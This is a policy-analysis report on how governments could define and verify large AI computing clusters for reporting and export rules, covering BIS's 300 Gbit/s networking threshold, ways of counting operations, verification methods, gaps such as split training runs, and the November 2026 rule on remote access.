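Whether a government needs to know how sites are networked depends on what it wants to measure. If it wants to know how much AI hardware the country has, it can add up the hardware at every site without knowing which sites are linked. A low reporting threshold for each site would help more with this than a better definition of a cluster. But if it wants to know how large a model one company could train, it should add sites together only when they can work together, so it needs information about their network.

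Limits on access can define a cluster by its location or by its network. A location test is workable for physical shipments because the chips have a destination. But a customer who rents computing power can use chips in another country, or in several data centers at once. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not previously stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips required a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken this position since 2009.

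The November 2026 rule requires a license to supply chips to a data center if the exporter knows that the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. If the limit applied only to single data centers, a customer could rent just under the permitted amount at each of several sites. The rule therefore also counts computing power across linked data centers.

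## How would a regulator measure a cluster's networking speed?

Any rule that counts linked sites as one cluster has to specify how fast the links must be. The 2024 BIS proposal covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". The Federal Register text doesn't specify where in the network to measure or whether to add up parallel links, and an engineer would need to know both to apply the threshold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained to BIS that the proposal "lacks the specificity that companies need", though its example was about repeated reports on the same cluster, not networks.

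### What the 300 Gbit/s could refer to

The possible meanings of networking speed differ widely, even for a single system. NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD is a standard design for clusters of its new Rubin chips. *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes eight-chip servers that customers install in units of 72. The fully tested version goes up to 16 units, or 9,216 chips. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, each server has eight ports (sockets for network cables) on the network that carries training traffic, and each port can send 800 Gbit/s.

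| Meaning | What an engineer would measure | Value for a SuperPOD with 9,216 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per port | One port | 800 Gbit/s |
| Speed per chip | All ports that serve one chip | 800 Gbit/s |
| Speed per server | All eight ports of one server | 6,400 Gbit/s |
| Sum of parallel links | All links from one 72-server unit to the rest of the cluster | 460,800 Gbit/s |
| Bisection bandwidth | All links across the narrowest cut that divides the cluster into equal halves | 3,686,400 Gbit/s |
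| Speed between sites | One link to another site | Not part of the design |

The two largest values follow from the network's layout, which NVIDIA calls "non-blocking". Any group of servers can send data to the other servers at the full speed of the group's ports. A unit has 576 of these ports, and half the cluster has 4,608.

Whether a link between sites exceeds BIS's threshold depends on whether "link" means a port or a pair of fibers. The fastest equipment that Chen and colleagues list for these links runs at 200 Gbit/s per port, which is below the threshold. But one pair of fibers can carry many of these signals at once, for a total of up to 51,200 Gbit/s in Epoch AI's study of linked sites, which is far above it.

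Every value inside the SuperPOD is above 300 Gbit/s, so for a new cluster in one building it makes no difference which meaning BIS intended. It does matter for older clusters and for links between sites. For example, a server with eight 200 Gbit/s ports is below the threshold per port but above it in total, at 1,600 Gbit/s.

BIS seems to have had single ports in mind when it chose 300 Gbit/s. NVIDIA lists 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s as the Ethernet speeds of its current network card. No standard speed lies between 200 and 400, so a threshold of 300 separates the two. That threshold would be an odd choice for a total per server or per site, because those totals can take many more values.

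Even a single port's speed is a sum, though. The same card sends at most 200 Gbit/s over each electrical lane, so an 800 Gbit/s port combines at least four lanes. Any rule will therefore have to add some speeds together, and it needs to specify where to stop.

The word "machine" is also undefined. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 Rubin chips, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four chips and eight 800 Gbit/s ports per server. If the machine is the server, its speed is again 6,400 Gbit/s. If the machine is the rack, which has 144 such ports according to NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, its speed is 115,200 Gbit/s.

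Units can cause confusion too. In its specifications for the same rack, NVIDIA gives each chip a networking bandwidth of 0.45 terabytes per second, or 3,600 Gbit/s. This figure counts both directions, so the chip can send only 1,800 Gbit/s. Excluding the chip's 200 Gbit/s share of separate cards for storage and other traffic leaves 1,600. A company could justify reporting any of these three figures for the same chip.

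### Measuring the narrowest cut

Bisection bandwidth is the measure closest to what limits a cluster when all its parts have to exchange data. To find it, an engineer considers every way of dividing the machines into two equal groups, adds up the bandwidth of the links between the groups for each, and takes the smallest total. These links matter because, according to the University of Washington's *Bisection Bandwidth*, about half the data has to cross them if processors communicate at random.

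A fixed threshold of 300 Gbit/s would make little sense for this measure, because bisection bandwidth grows with the size of the cluster. The SuperPOD's bisection bandwidth is about 12,000 times that threshold. A regulator would have to divide bisection bandwidth by the number of chips, which gives 400 Gbit/s per chip for the SuperPOD. Google Cloud reports a bisection bandwidth of 47 million Gbit/s for its Virgo network, which can link 134,000 of Google's TPU 8t chips. That is about 350 Gbit/s per chip.

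Bisection bandwidth can be very hard to calculate. *Network Throughput Optimization via Error Correcting Codes* (2013) classes the problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. *Measuring and Understanding Throughput of Network Topologies* (2014) compared bisection bandwidth with actual capacity in 115 networks of eight types. The networks were small because checking every way of dividing a network in two was feasible only up to about 20 nodes. Bisection bandwidth predicted capacity accurately for five of the eight types, and the largest error was 56.3%.

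These difficulties are smaller in practice because large AI clusters usually have regular layouts, like the SuperPOD's, so an engineer can calculate the networking speed from the design. For links between sites, a regulator can count each site as one node, and four sites can be split into equal halves in only three ways.

A more practical problem is that measuring bandwidth between equal halves can miss a bottleneck. Suppose 1,600 Gbit/s links join three sites to each other, while a fourth site has a single 200 Gbit/s link to one of them. Every equal division cuts at least two of the fast links, so the bisection bandwidth is 3,200 Gbit/s, even though the fourth site can exchange data with the others at only 200 Gbit/s.

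Bisection bandwidth also fits badly with the term "transitively connected". If the definition sets a minimum speed for each link, a regulator can start at any server and follow every link that meets it to find the cluster's edge. Bisection bandwidth can be calculated only after someone has chosen which machines to include.

### Four halls

Suppose a company owns four halls in a row, A, B, C and D, a few kilometers apart, with 10,000 Rubin chips in each. Each hall has a theoretical maximum of 0.4×10^20 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so it takes three halls to exceed the threshold of 10^20 OP/s. The network inside each hall is fast enough, and the links between halls count as data center networking. Each pair of neighboring halls is connected at 400 Gbit/s, either by one 400 Gbit/s link or by two 200 Gbit/s links.

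| A to B | B to C | C to D | Links judged singly | Parallel links summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 400 | Two of 200 | One of 400 | A+B and C+D, 0.8×10^20 each: nothing to report | All four, 1.6×10^20: reportable |
| One of 400 | One of 400 | Two of 200 | A+B+C, 1.2×10^20: reportable, without D | All four, 1.6×10^20: reportable |
| Two of 200 | Two of 200 | Two of 200 | Four separate halls, 0.4×10^20 each: nothing to report | All four, 1.6×10^20: reportable |

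The three networks can move the same amount of data. Sending the 140-gigabyte gradient of a model with 70 billion parameters from one hall to the next takes 2.8 seconds over one 400 Gbit/s link, and just as long if software divides it between two 200 Gbit/s links. But if the regulator measures each link separately, the company reports three halls with one of the networks and none with the other two. Adding up the links' speeds is clearly better for a rule about what the halls can do together, and a treaty that researchers proposed in 2025 specifies a sum.

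A regulator that sums link speeds must also decide which links to count. If hall A has one 200 Gbit/s link to hall B and another to hall C, it can send 400 Gbit/s in total but only 200 directly to either hall. With a threshold between those two speeds, a rule that adds up the links between each pair of halls would exclude A from the cluster, while a rule that adds up all the links leaving a hall would include it. The total leaving the hall is the better measure if B and C have a fast link to each other, because A can then send data to either one by both routes.

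### How a whole fleet becomes one cluster

Suppose a cloud company has 5,000 Rubin chips at each of 20 sites across a country, and 400 Gbit/s links join the sites in a chain. Each site has a theoretical maximum of 0.2×10^20 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a fifth of the threshold. Under BIS's wording, if long-distance links count, the company owns one cluster of 100,000 chips with 4×10^20 OP/s.

These chips could hardly train one model together using ordinary methods. In the middle of the row, 50,000 chips on each side share a single 400 Gbit/s link. That leaves 8 Mbit/s per chip, less than the 60 Mbit/s that Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed. A chip in a SuperPOD has 100,000 times as much bandwidth. The wording produces this result because it sets the same minimum speed for a link between two servers as for a link between two halves of a national network.

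Summing parallel links makes such mergers more likely, because several slow links between each pair of a company's sites may together exceed 300 Gbit/s. Two cloud companies' machines might even count as one cluster if the companies exchange internet traffic over a 400 Gbit/s connection. BIS's proposal would probably have avoided this absurd result, because it applied to a cluster that somebody acquires, develops or comes into possession of, and neither company possesses the other's machines.

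For some companies, though, a cluster of many sites is realistic. Google Cloud writes that it can now extend training "beyond a single cluster", and in the next sentence describes more than a million chips as "a single training cluster". Google evidently uses the word for both an individual cluster and the larger system that joins several of them. A regulator that asked Google for the size of its largest cluster could receive the figure for either.

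### Settings, schedules and storage networks

A company's installed equipment can be much faster than the network it is running. NVIDIA's current network card can run at any of the standard speeds from 25 to 800 Gbit/s. Cisco describes a design for the previous generation of chips in which each card has two 400 Gbit/s ports. The recommended version connects the ports to two separate networks, but a simpler version uses one port and leaves the other idle. NVIDIA also advises customers who buy less than a full unit of 72 servers to install the switches and cables for the full unit.

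BIS's words "connected by" suggest that the configured speed counts, since a link set to 200 Gbit/s doesn't connect anything at more than 300 Gbit/s. But an owner can change the setting without buying new hardware. For computing power, the proposal avoided this problem by using the theoretical maximum, which includes idle chips. A rule could likewise count the highest networking speed that the equipment at both ends of a link supports. It would have to exclude fiber with no equipment attached, because it has no definite speed.

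BIS also specified no averaging period and no allowance for other traffic. A company might lease a 400 Gbit/s link for 12 hours a night, which averages 200 Gbit/s over the day. Its customers' traffic might instead take up 60% of a permanent 400 Gbit/s link, leaving 160 Gbit/s for training. Because companies would have reported every quarter, the simplest solution would have been to count any link that reached the threshold speed during the quarter.

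A server is also connected to more than one network. In the SuperPOD, a separate network with 400 Gbit/s links connects the servers to storage. It can carry 38,400 Gbit/s for each unit, a twelfth of the training network's capacity. If an owner disconnected two units' training networks from each other but left both units on the same storage network, the units would still be one cluster under BIS's wording. A third network, used for maintenance, connects each server at only 1 Gbit/s and would not count.

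The largest uncertainty is still whether "data center networking" includes long-distance fiber. Company usage favors a broad reading. Google calls Virgo a "data center fabric", and Google Cloud writes that it can extend across several data centers. That makes it harder to argue that the term covers only connections inside one building. It is weaker evidence that the term covers a line leased from a telephone company, which carries the same data but which few engineers would call part of a data center.

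### Who reports when owners differ

If the four halls had two owners instead of one, with halls A and B belonging to one company and C and D to another, each company would have 0.8×10^20 OP/s. Neither would possess a cluster above the threshold, however fast the links were, but the two companies could still train a model together.

BIS defines a company as a corporation, partnership, association or "any other organized group of persons", so it could argue that a joint training project counts as an organized group and has to report all four halls. The two companies could dispute this, because the examples BIS gave were academic institutions and research centers, so it was probably thinking of organizations that are not businesses.

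A building and the hardware inside it can also have different owners. NVIDIA's SuperPOD customers own and manage their hardware even when it is in a commercial data center, so the building's owner has no cluster to report. It is less clear who must report rented hardware, because the proposal doesn't explain whether a customer who rents all the chips in a hall has "come into possession" of them. If both the cloud company and the customer report the hall, the government will count it twice unless the reports identify the site.

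National borders create a similar gap. The proposal covered entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. Hall D therefore counts if a US company's Canadian branch owns it, but may not if the owner is a subsidiary organized under Canadian law, even though the same fiber connects it to the other three halls.

### Counting operations

The computing half of the test is just as ambiguous, because the proposal didn't specify a number format. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halves the number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 OP/s. For Rubin chips, which can also train with 4-bit numbers, the choice of format changes the number needed by a factor of almost nine.

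| Chip | Number format | Peak without sparsity, in trillion OP/s | Chips for 10^20 OP/s | Trillion OP/s × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 989.5 | 101,000 | 15,832 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 | 15,832 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 25,000 | 64,000 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 5,700 | 140,000 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 2,900 | 140,000 |
| Google TPU 8t | 4-bit | 12,600 | 7,900 | 50,400 |

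The TPU 8t row comes from StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, which gives 1.21×10^20 OP/s for a "superpod" of 9,600 chips, so one superpod passes the threshold in 4-bit arithmetic. The largest tested SuperPOD has 0.37×10^20 OP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.6×10^20 in 8-bit and 3.2×10^20 in 4-bit, so it is reportable in 8-bit and 4-bit but not in 16-bit.

BIS's phrase "for AI training" doesn't narrow this down, because NVIDIA advertises training speeds in all three. The proposal gave "integer or floating-point operations" as examples and excluded only sparsity. The most natural reading is that the highest figure without sparsity counts, which for Rubin chips is the 4-bit one.

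On that reading, 40 NVL72 racks are a reportable cluster. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, so the threshold corresponds to about 7 megawatts in 4-bit arithmetic, 14 in 8-bit and 63 in 16-bit. A 7-megawatt cluster fits easily into one building, and its owner has to report it even if it has no link to another site.

As with the two campuses, each of the four halls is reportable by itself when its computing speed is measured with 8-bit numbers, at 1.75×10^20 OP/s. The links between the halls then determine only whether the company reports four clusters or one.

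Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, largely removes this ambiguity. It multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

As in BIS's proposal, a multiplication plus an addition counts as two operations, and speedups from sparsity don't count. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result applies. The last column of the table shows the effect of these rules. An H100 has the same value in both formats, because halving the length of the numbers doubles its speed. A Rubin chip has a TPP of 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents, which is the same in 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

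Converted at 16 bits, 10^20 OP/s equals 1.6 billion TPP. An owner would reach that threshold with about 101,000 H100s or 11,400 Rubin chips, whatever number format it used for training. Each of the four halls has 1.4 billion TPP, just under the threshold, so whether they exceed it together would again depend on the links between them.

The owner and the regulator would calculate the same TPP, but the measure is imperfect because it weights an operation on 8-bit numbers at exactly half of one on 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's Rubin chips are comparatively slow at 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer who trains only in that format gets less than half the performance that the chip's TPP suggests.

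### Checking a reported figure

A regulator could check a company's figures by reviewing its records, inspecting the site, or using hardware that reports its own connections. Ansari rates such methods on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative.

A regulator could most easily start with records. Ansari rates cloud companies' existing records as currently deployable. Invoices show which cards and switches a company bought, and configuration files show the speeds at which they run. Operators of large clusters also use management software that maps the network. O'Gara and colleagues name several such programs for NVIDIA's products, including UFM, which is part of the SuperPOD.

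The drawback is that the owner controls the software. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a government could rely on it for enforcement without creating cheap ways to tamper with it. The tools also differ between equipment suppliers, and a company's records cover only its own network. For leased fiber between sites, a regulator could check those records against the fiber company's contracts.

Ansari also rates physical inspection as deployable now. In a 9,216-chip SuperPOD, the training network has 128 switches that connect to servers and 72 that connect those switches to each other. Inspectors could check the switch models and trace a sample of cables in a reasonable time. To measure links between sites, they would look for where fiber enters each building and identify the equipment at both ends.

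A regulator could inspect the hardware to find the installed speeds and read configuration files to find the speeds in use. Inspectors could also ask the owner to send a terabyte from one hall to another and time the transfer, which takes 20 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and 40 seconds at 200 Gbit/s. The link's true speed could be higher than the measured speed, because the owner could slow the link for the test. Inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.

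Hardware could in principle attest to a cluster's configuration. Some AI chips already contain a secret key, installed at the factory, that they can use to sign statements about themselves for others to verify. Each chip or network card would have to sign a list of the devices it exchanges data with. No single component has information about the whole layout. O'Gara and colleagues explain that a server's main processor can detect its own network connections, and that network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly attached to them. But a regulator that collected all the lists could combine them to find out which machines are connected, directly or through other devices.

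O'Gara and colleagues also suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip. Only chips with the right keys could then work together, so whoever issues the keys would know which chips belong to the cluster. The system would have to handle frequent hardware replacements, because chips and network parts often fail in large clusters. A few compromised devices could defeat it by passing averaged gradients between two clusters that appear to be separate.

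Attestation by protected areas inside chips doesn't yet work at the necessary scale. Ansari rates it as requiring research and development, partly because the versions available at the time did not support jobs on many chips. NVIDIA now advertises protection that covers a whole Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips, but a cluster of Rubin chips at the 10^20 OP/s threshold has between 40 and 350 such racks, depending on the number format.

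Verifying a chip's location is closer to practical use. The chip answers a signed message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that setting it up and running it for several years would cost less than a million dollars. Location checks could confirm a company's list of sites, but not the speed of the links between them.

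## What gaps do network-based definitions leave, and what could close them?

Even if a regulator settles how to measure a network, a bandwidth threshold can miss important hardware. In October 2022, before the United States proposed a threshold for clusters, its export controls on AI chips set a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Manufacturers responded with versions that had slower connections, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit.

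### The 2022 limit on chip links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to sell a chip to China if the chip reached both of two limits. One was a computing speed of 4,800, calculated in nearly the same way as total processing performance (TPP). The other was a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and all the chip's connections except those to ordinary working memory. That is 4,800 Gbit/s in the units of the cluster rules, or 2,400 in each direction. BIS used the highest figures the manufacturer gave in a manual or brochure.

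This control did not cover a chip that stayed below either limit. Nvidia slowed the links of its two best AI chips and kept selling them in China. According to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, Nvidia put the first slowed version, the A800, into production in the third quarter of 2022. It announced the second, the H800, in March 2023.

| Chip | Transfer rate, in gigabytes per second |
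|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800, for China | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800, for China | 400 |
| Biren BR100, as first announced | 640 |
| Biren BR100, later figures | 448 to 576 |

Biren is a Chinese startup that relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips. TechNode (2022) reported that Biren had lowered the BR100's rate to 576, while Hackaday found figures between 448 and 512 on the company's website. Some of the difference may come from how the rate was calculated, since a Biren engineer told the Financial Times that there were several ways to do it. Some researchers also suspected that Biren had only disabled parts of the chip and could re-enable them later.

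The H800's slower links were a fairly small handicap for Nvidia's customers. According to industry experts cited in a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2023), the H800 was likely to take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, still expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, because its older hardware was even slower. One industry source said a training run might cost $20 million instead of $10 million, which would not stop a company like Alibaba or Baidu.

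DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because the links inside each server were too slow for it, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). They used pipeline parallelism instead, overlapped communication with computing, and gave each server eight 400 Gbit/s network cards to make up for some of the missing bandwidth. The bandwidth limit required extra engineering work and restricted DeepSeek's choice of methods, but did not keep it from training a very large model.

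The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the transfer rate from its criteria in October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) cites public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The text of the new rule is more direct: BIS had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. (One reply to a commenter in the same text says that BIS kept the transfer rate, but the new limits don't include it.) CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the transfer-rate criterion.

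The new rule restricted data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security added density so that buyers couldn't get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. Officials said this threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. But dropping the bandwidth condition was enough to capture the H800, because it computes about as fast as an H100 for AI work and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit.

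Nvidia kept designing chips to fit the rules. SemiAnalysis reported that its next models for China, the H20, L20 and L2, were right at the new limits on performance and density. Any numerical limit encourages this, but the limit on link speed was especially weak because Nvidia could lower the transfer rate by a third or more without making the chips much less useful, while lowering computing speed reduces a chip's value to customers more.

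In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced a different bandwidth measure. Under it, officials decide case by case on exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Previously they would have refused most applications to export these chips. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory, so it affects what a single chip can do but not how well many chips work together.

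Exporters must also state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent US laboratory must check it, but the policy sets no bandwidth limit. A cluster rule could likewise require owners to report network speed without using it to determine who must report.

BIS's 2024 cluster definition had the same weakness as the 2022 chip rule: a cluster had to exceed both a computing limit and a networking limit, so owners could avoid the rule by staying under either one. But owners have little reason to avoid a light reporting duty, whereas Nvidia stood to lose most of its AI chip sales in a large market. The chip case is therefore mainly a warning for cluster rules that impose license requirements or bans.

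### Links just below the threshold

A threshold of 300 Gbit/s excludes clusters with 200 Gbit/s networks, which can be fast enough for large training runs. One of the two-site runs calculated earlier, with 70 billion parameters and large batches, needed only 140 Gbit/s between its sites. Under BIS's proposal, an owner could have had more than 10^20 OP/s in a single building and nothing to report because its network was one generation old.

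The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. Setting it at 100 Gbit/s, the figure in the executive order, would bring that building under the definition. But network ports come in a few standard speeds, so each reduction brings in a whole generation of equipment, much of it used in ordinary cloud services. Each reduction also leaves a gap just below the new threshold.

A better solution might follow the 2023 chip rule, which restricts chips that reach either a high limit on computing power alone or a lower limit combined with high density. A cluster rule could likewise require reports above 10^20 OP/s if the network is fast, and above perhaps 3×10^20 OP/s at any network speed. A slow network would then exempt medium-sized clusters but not the largest. However, regulators would need another way to decide which machines count as one cluster under the higher limit, such as a shared site or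 owner.

Governments could also restrict the networking equipment itself. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments setting export controls pay attention to the equipment that connects chips inside a server and to the bandwidth and latency of chip memory. Low-communication training strengthens the case for restricting this equipment, because it reduces the traffic between distant groups of chips but not the traffic within each group. However, BIS abandoned its limit on links of this kind in 2023, and DeepSeek showed that a skilled team could work with slower ones.

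Controls on equipment outside the server would affect many more buyers, because telephone companies, banks and universities also buy fast switches. When a commenter asked about routers and switches whose components met the 2022 chip limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. Export restrictions would also not help a government find out which clusters exist in its own country.

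### One job on several clusters

BIS's proposed threshold applied to each cluster separately. An owner with three unconnected sites of 0.9×10^20 OP/s each would have had nothing to report, despite a total of 2.7×10^20 OP/s. Customers who rent computing power from several cloud companies are even harder to detect, because no single provider knows how much they rent in total.

Compute structuring is named after the crime of splitting up a large cash deposit to avoid the report that US banks must file. Kryś and colleagues conclude that low-communication methods have made it "significantly more feasible than before" to divide a training run into parallel parts, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

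A rule could close the first part of this gap by counting all the AI chips a company owns, without defining a cluster. It would change little for the largest owners, which already have single sites above the threshold. Most of the new reports would come from medium-sized companies with several smaller sites, including many that only run finished models for users. The rule would also have to specify how to count subsidiaries and joint ventures, or an owner's total would depend on its corporate structure.

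Counting computing power by owner doesn't help when it is rented, because a regulator then needs totals by customer. Cloud companies would first have to know who their customers are. Ansari describes proposals for identity checks that cover a customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose, and considers such checks straightforward for any one provider. Export licensing already requires something similar. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter must list remote users based in China and seven other places, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized customers.

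Ansari also cites Egan and Heim's proposal that providers add up the chip-hours each customer uses. The provider would get a warning when a customer reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. If a customer splits that run equally among four providers, each counts 17.5 million hours, too few to trigger a warning set at half the threshold. Someone would need all four totals to determine the size of the run.

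This is why Kryś and colleagues think providers would need to share information. They write that providers might detect a divided run from how much data a group of machines exchanges and which network addresses it communicates with, but that this will be difficult if each provider sees only its own part. They also think work on customer checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly.

Sharing totals with each other is commercially sensitive for cloud providers because they are competitors and a customer's use of computing power can reveal its plans. Providers could avoid most of this problem by sending the totals to the government instead. The totals would still leave out foreign providers that don't take part and hardware that developers own.

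Another option is a clause against splitting, which the US chip controls have had since 2022. As CSET explains, a company must calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so several weaker chips on one board count together. That clause is easy to apply because a circuit board has a clear physical boundary, but a similar clause for clusters, which have no such boundary, would have to refer to what the machines do or why the owner separated them.

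One version of the rule would count all machines that work on the same training run, however they are connected. This fits the rule's purpose well, but the duty to report might begin only once the run was planned or under way, so the government would lose the early notice that a hardware rule is supposed to give. Another version would prohibit owners from dividing a cluster to avoid reporting. The government would have to prove intent, which is hard when companies also build several smaller sites to get enough power.

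Chip registries avoid the question of intent. A registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, so it would include small and unconnected sites, unlike the one Chaudhry proposed to BIS.

A registry of individual chips would also help with a problem a commenter raised about the 2022 export controls. A buyer could add machines to an existing computer until it became a supercomputer, so sellers could not rely on the buyer's original statement about its use. Ansari argues more broadly that export controls rely on governments to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect resale through third countries and stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but don't give them the ability to do any of these things.

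A registry would provide some of them, but owners would have to report every sale, move and replacement, and the government would have to find the millions of chips already in use. The registry would also be valuable to foreign spies, and it wouldn't show which chips were working on the same job.

Chips that count their own operations could fill in some of that information. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100 and allow only as much computing as a license permits. Dividing the work among sites would not change the total, provided someone added up the counts. There are no working prototypes, and Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature.

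### Training that needs little bandwidth

In simulations, Streaming DiLoCo, Google DeepMind's low-communication training method, needed links of only 1 to 5 Gbit/s, far below the thresholds of 100 Gbit/s in the executive order and 300 Gbit/s in BIS's definition. Two large sites connected at 10 Gbit/s can therefore train one model together, but both definitions would treat them as separate clusters.

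A lower threshold can't solve this problem, because ordinary rented cloud machines in different regions already communicate at speeds similar to those Streaming DiLoCo needs. A definition that included every link fast enough for Streaming DiLoCo would merge most of a cloud company's machines around the world into a single cluster. The company would report about the same total as under a rule that adds up all its chips, but only after a lot of unnecessary work on its network.

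A useful definition has to rely on something other than the speed of the links between sites. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that thresholds for computing power alone leave a gap, and that a memory threshold for clusters would narrow it. A separate rule for training runs, as in Biden's order, also narrows the gap, because a developer that obeys it has to report a large run even if the run is split across two slowly connected sites. The hardware definition matters most when a developer doesn't report, which is also when the government most needs to know which sites could be working together.

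### Thresholds that age

Any fixed figure becomes outdated as hardware improves. Reaching 10^20 OP/s takes far fewer chips now than it did in 2023. The 300 Gbit/s condition excludes hardly any new clusters, but as long-distance links get faster, it could group more and more ordinary sites into single clusters.

Rules based on training runs have the same problem. Ansari points out that training compute grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, while the EU's AI Act sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act lets officials change the threshold but contains no formula for updating it automatically. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically.

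Whether a government should raise or lower the performance threshold over time depends on its goal. To limit the reporting burden, it should raise the threshold so that few companies have to report. A simple formula could tie the threshold to the performance of leading AI supercomputers, which has doubled about every nine months. The threshold would then have risen from 10^20 OP/s in October 2023 to about 1.9×10^21 in December 2026. But a government concerned with what a cluster can produce has reason to lower the threshold, because a cluster of 10^20 OP/s can still complete the same training run as in 2023, and better algorithms now produce a more capable model from that run.

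The bandwidth threshold raises a similar conflict. Faster chips finish each training step sooner and need faster links, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but low-communication methods can train over slower links, which is a reason to lower it. No formula can set the threshold without a decision about which kind of training the rule should cover.

Periodic revision leaves that decision to officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised in 2023 to keep reviewing its chip controls, including numerical limits that might need to change, and CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the controls every year. Revising them takes a lot of work. For the 2023 revision, BIS had to answer 43 sets of comments on 78 topics, and one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the original rule.

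Companies also asked for more time before new rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let buyers in China stockpile equipment. Such a delay could be safer for a reporting rule, because a company gains little by buying chips before it has to report them. The greater risk is that nobody finishes the revision, as apparently happened with BIS's 2024 cluster definition.

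### Chips still matter

These gaps are less serious because splitting a cluster increases the number of chips a developer needs. A training run divided among many groups takes more computing to produce an equally good model. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use computing power, but not how much they need, and they expect export controls on chips to remain relevant.

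Extra cost won't always stop a rich company, as the H800 showed. But a developer that spreads a very large run over many sites still has to buy or rent very many chips, and those transactions leave records. This is a reason to prefer remedies that count chips by owner or customer over refining the network speed threshold.

Skeptics might argue that computing is too general to govern in this way. The same chips can train a language model, simulate the climate or price financial products. BIS ran into this problem when it revised its chip controls. According to CSET, a TPP limit of 1,600 alone would have covered gaming chips and discontinued data center chips that the government did not want to restrict. BIS therefore also had to consider performance density and whether the manufacturer had designed or marketed the chip for data centers. One commenter worried that the 2022 rule's definition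 of an operation could include any data processing.

The objection is weak against a rule that only requires the owners of the very largest clusters to file reports. Few owners would have to report, and reporting wouldn't stop them from running climate simulations. The objection becomes stronger as a government lowers its thresholds to catch clusters that owners have split up. A rule that counted every site with a few hundred chips would reach universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, most of which will never train a large model.

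## How do current rules and proposals draw the line?

The US export rule of November 2026 defines linked data centers by what their network lets them do together. Morrison Foerster's summary contains no figure in gigabits per second. A treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2025 includes a bandwidth figure, but under it chips can also count as one cluster if they share a building or work on the same job. The European Union and California base their rules for the largest models on the number of operations used in training, so they don't need to define a cluster.

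### The export rule of November 2026

The rule added section 744.24 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, sent to data centers abroad. A supplier needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

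"Significant" means that the chips serving these customers have a combined total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power, of more than 12,000,000. This equals about 758 H100s. Ninety-five H100 servers with eight chips each are enough to exceed the threshold, and they draw just under a megawatt. Two racks of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips also exceed it. The threshold in BIS's 2024 cluster definition was about 130 times as high, converted at 16-bit precision.

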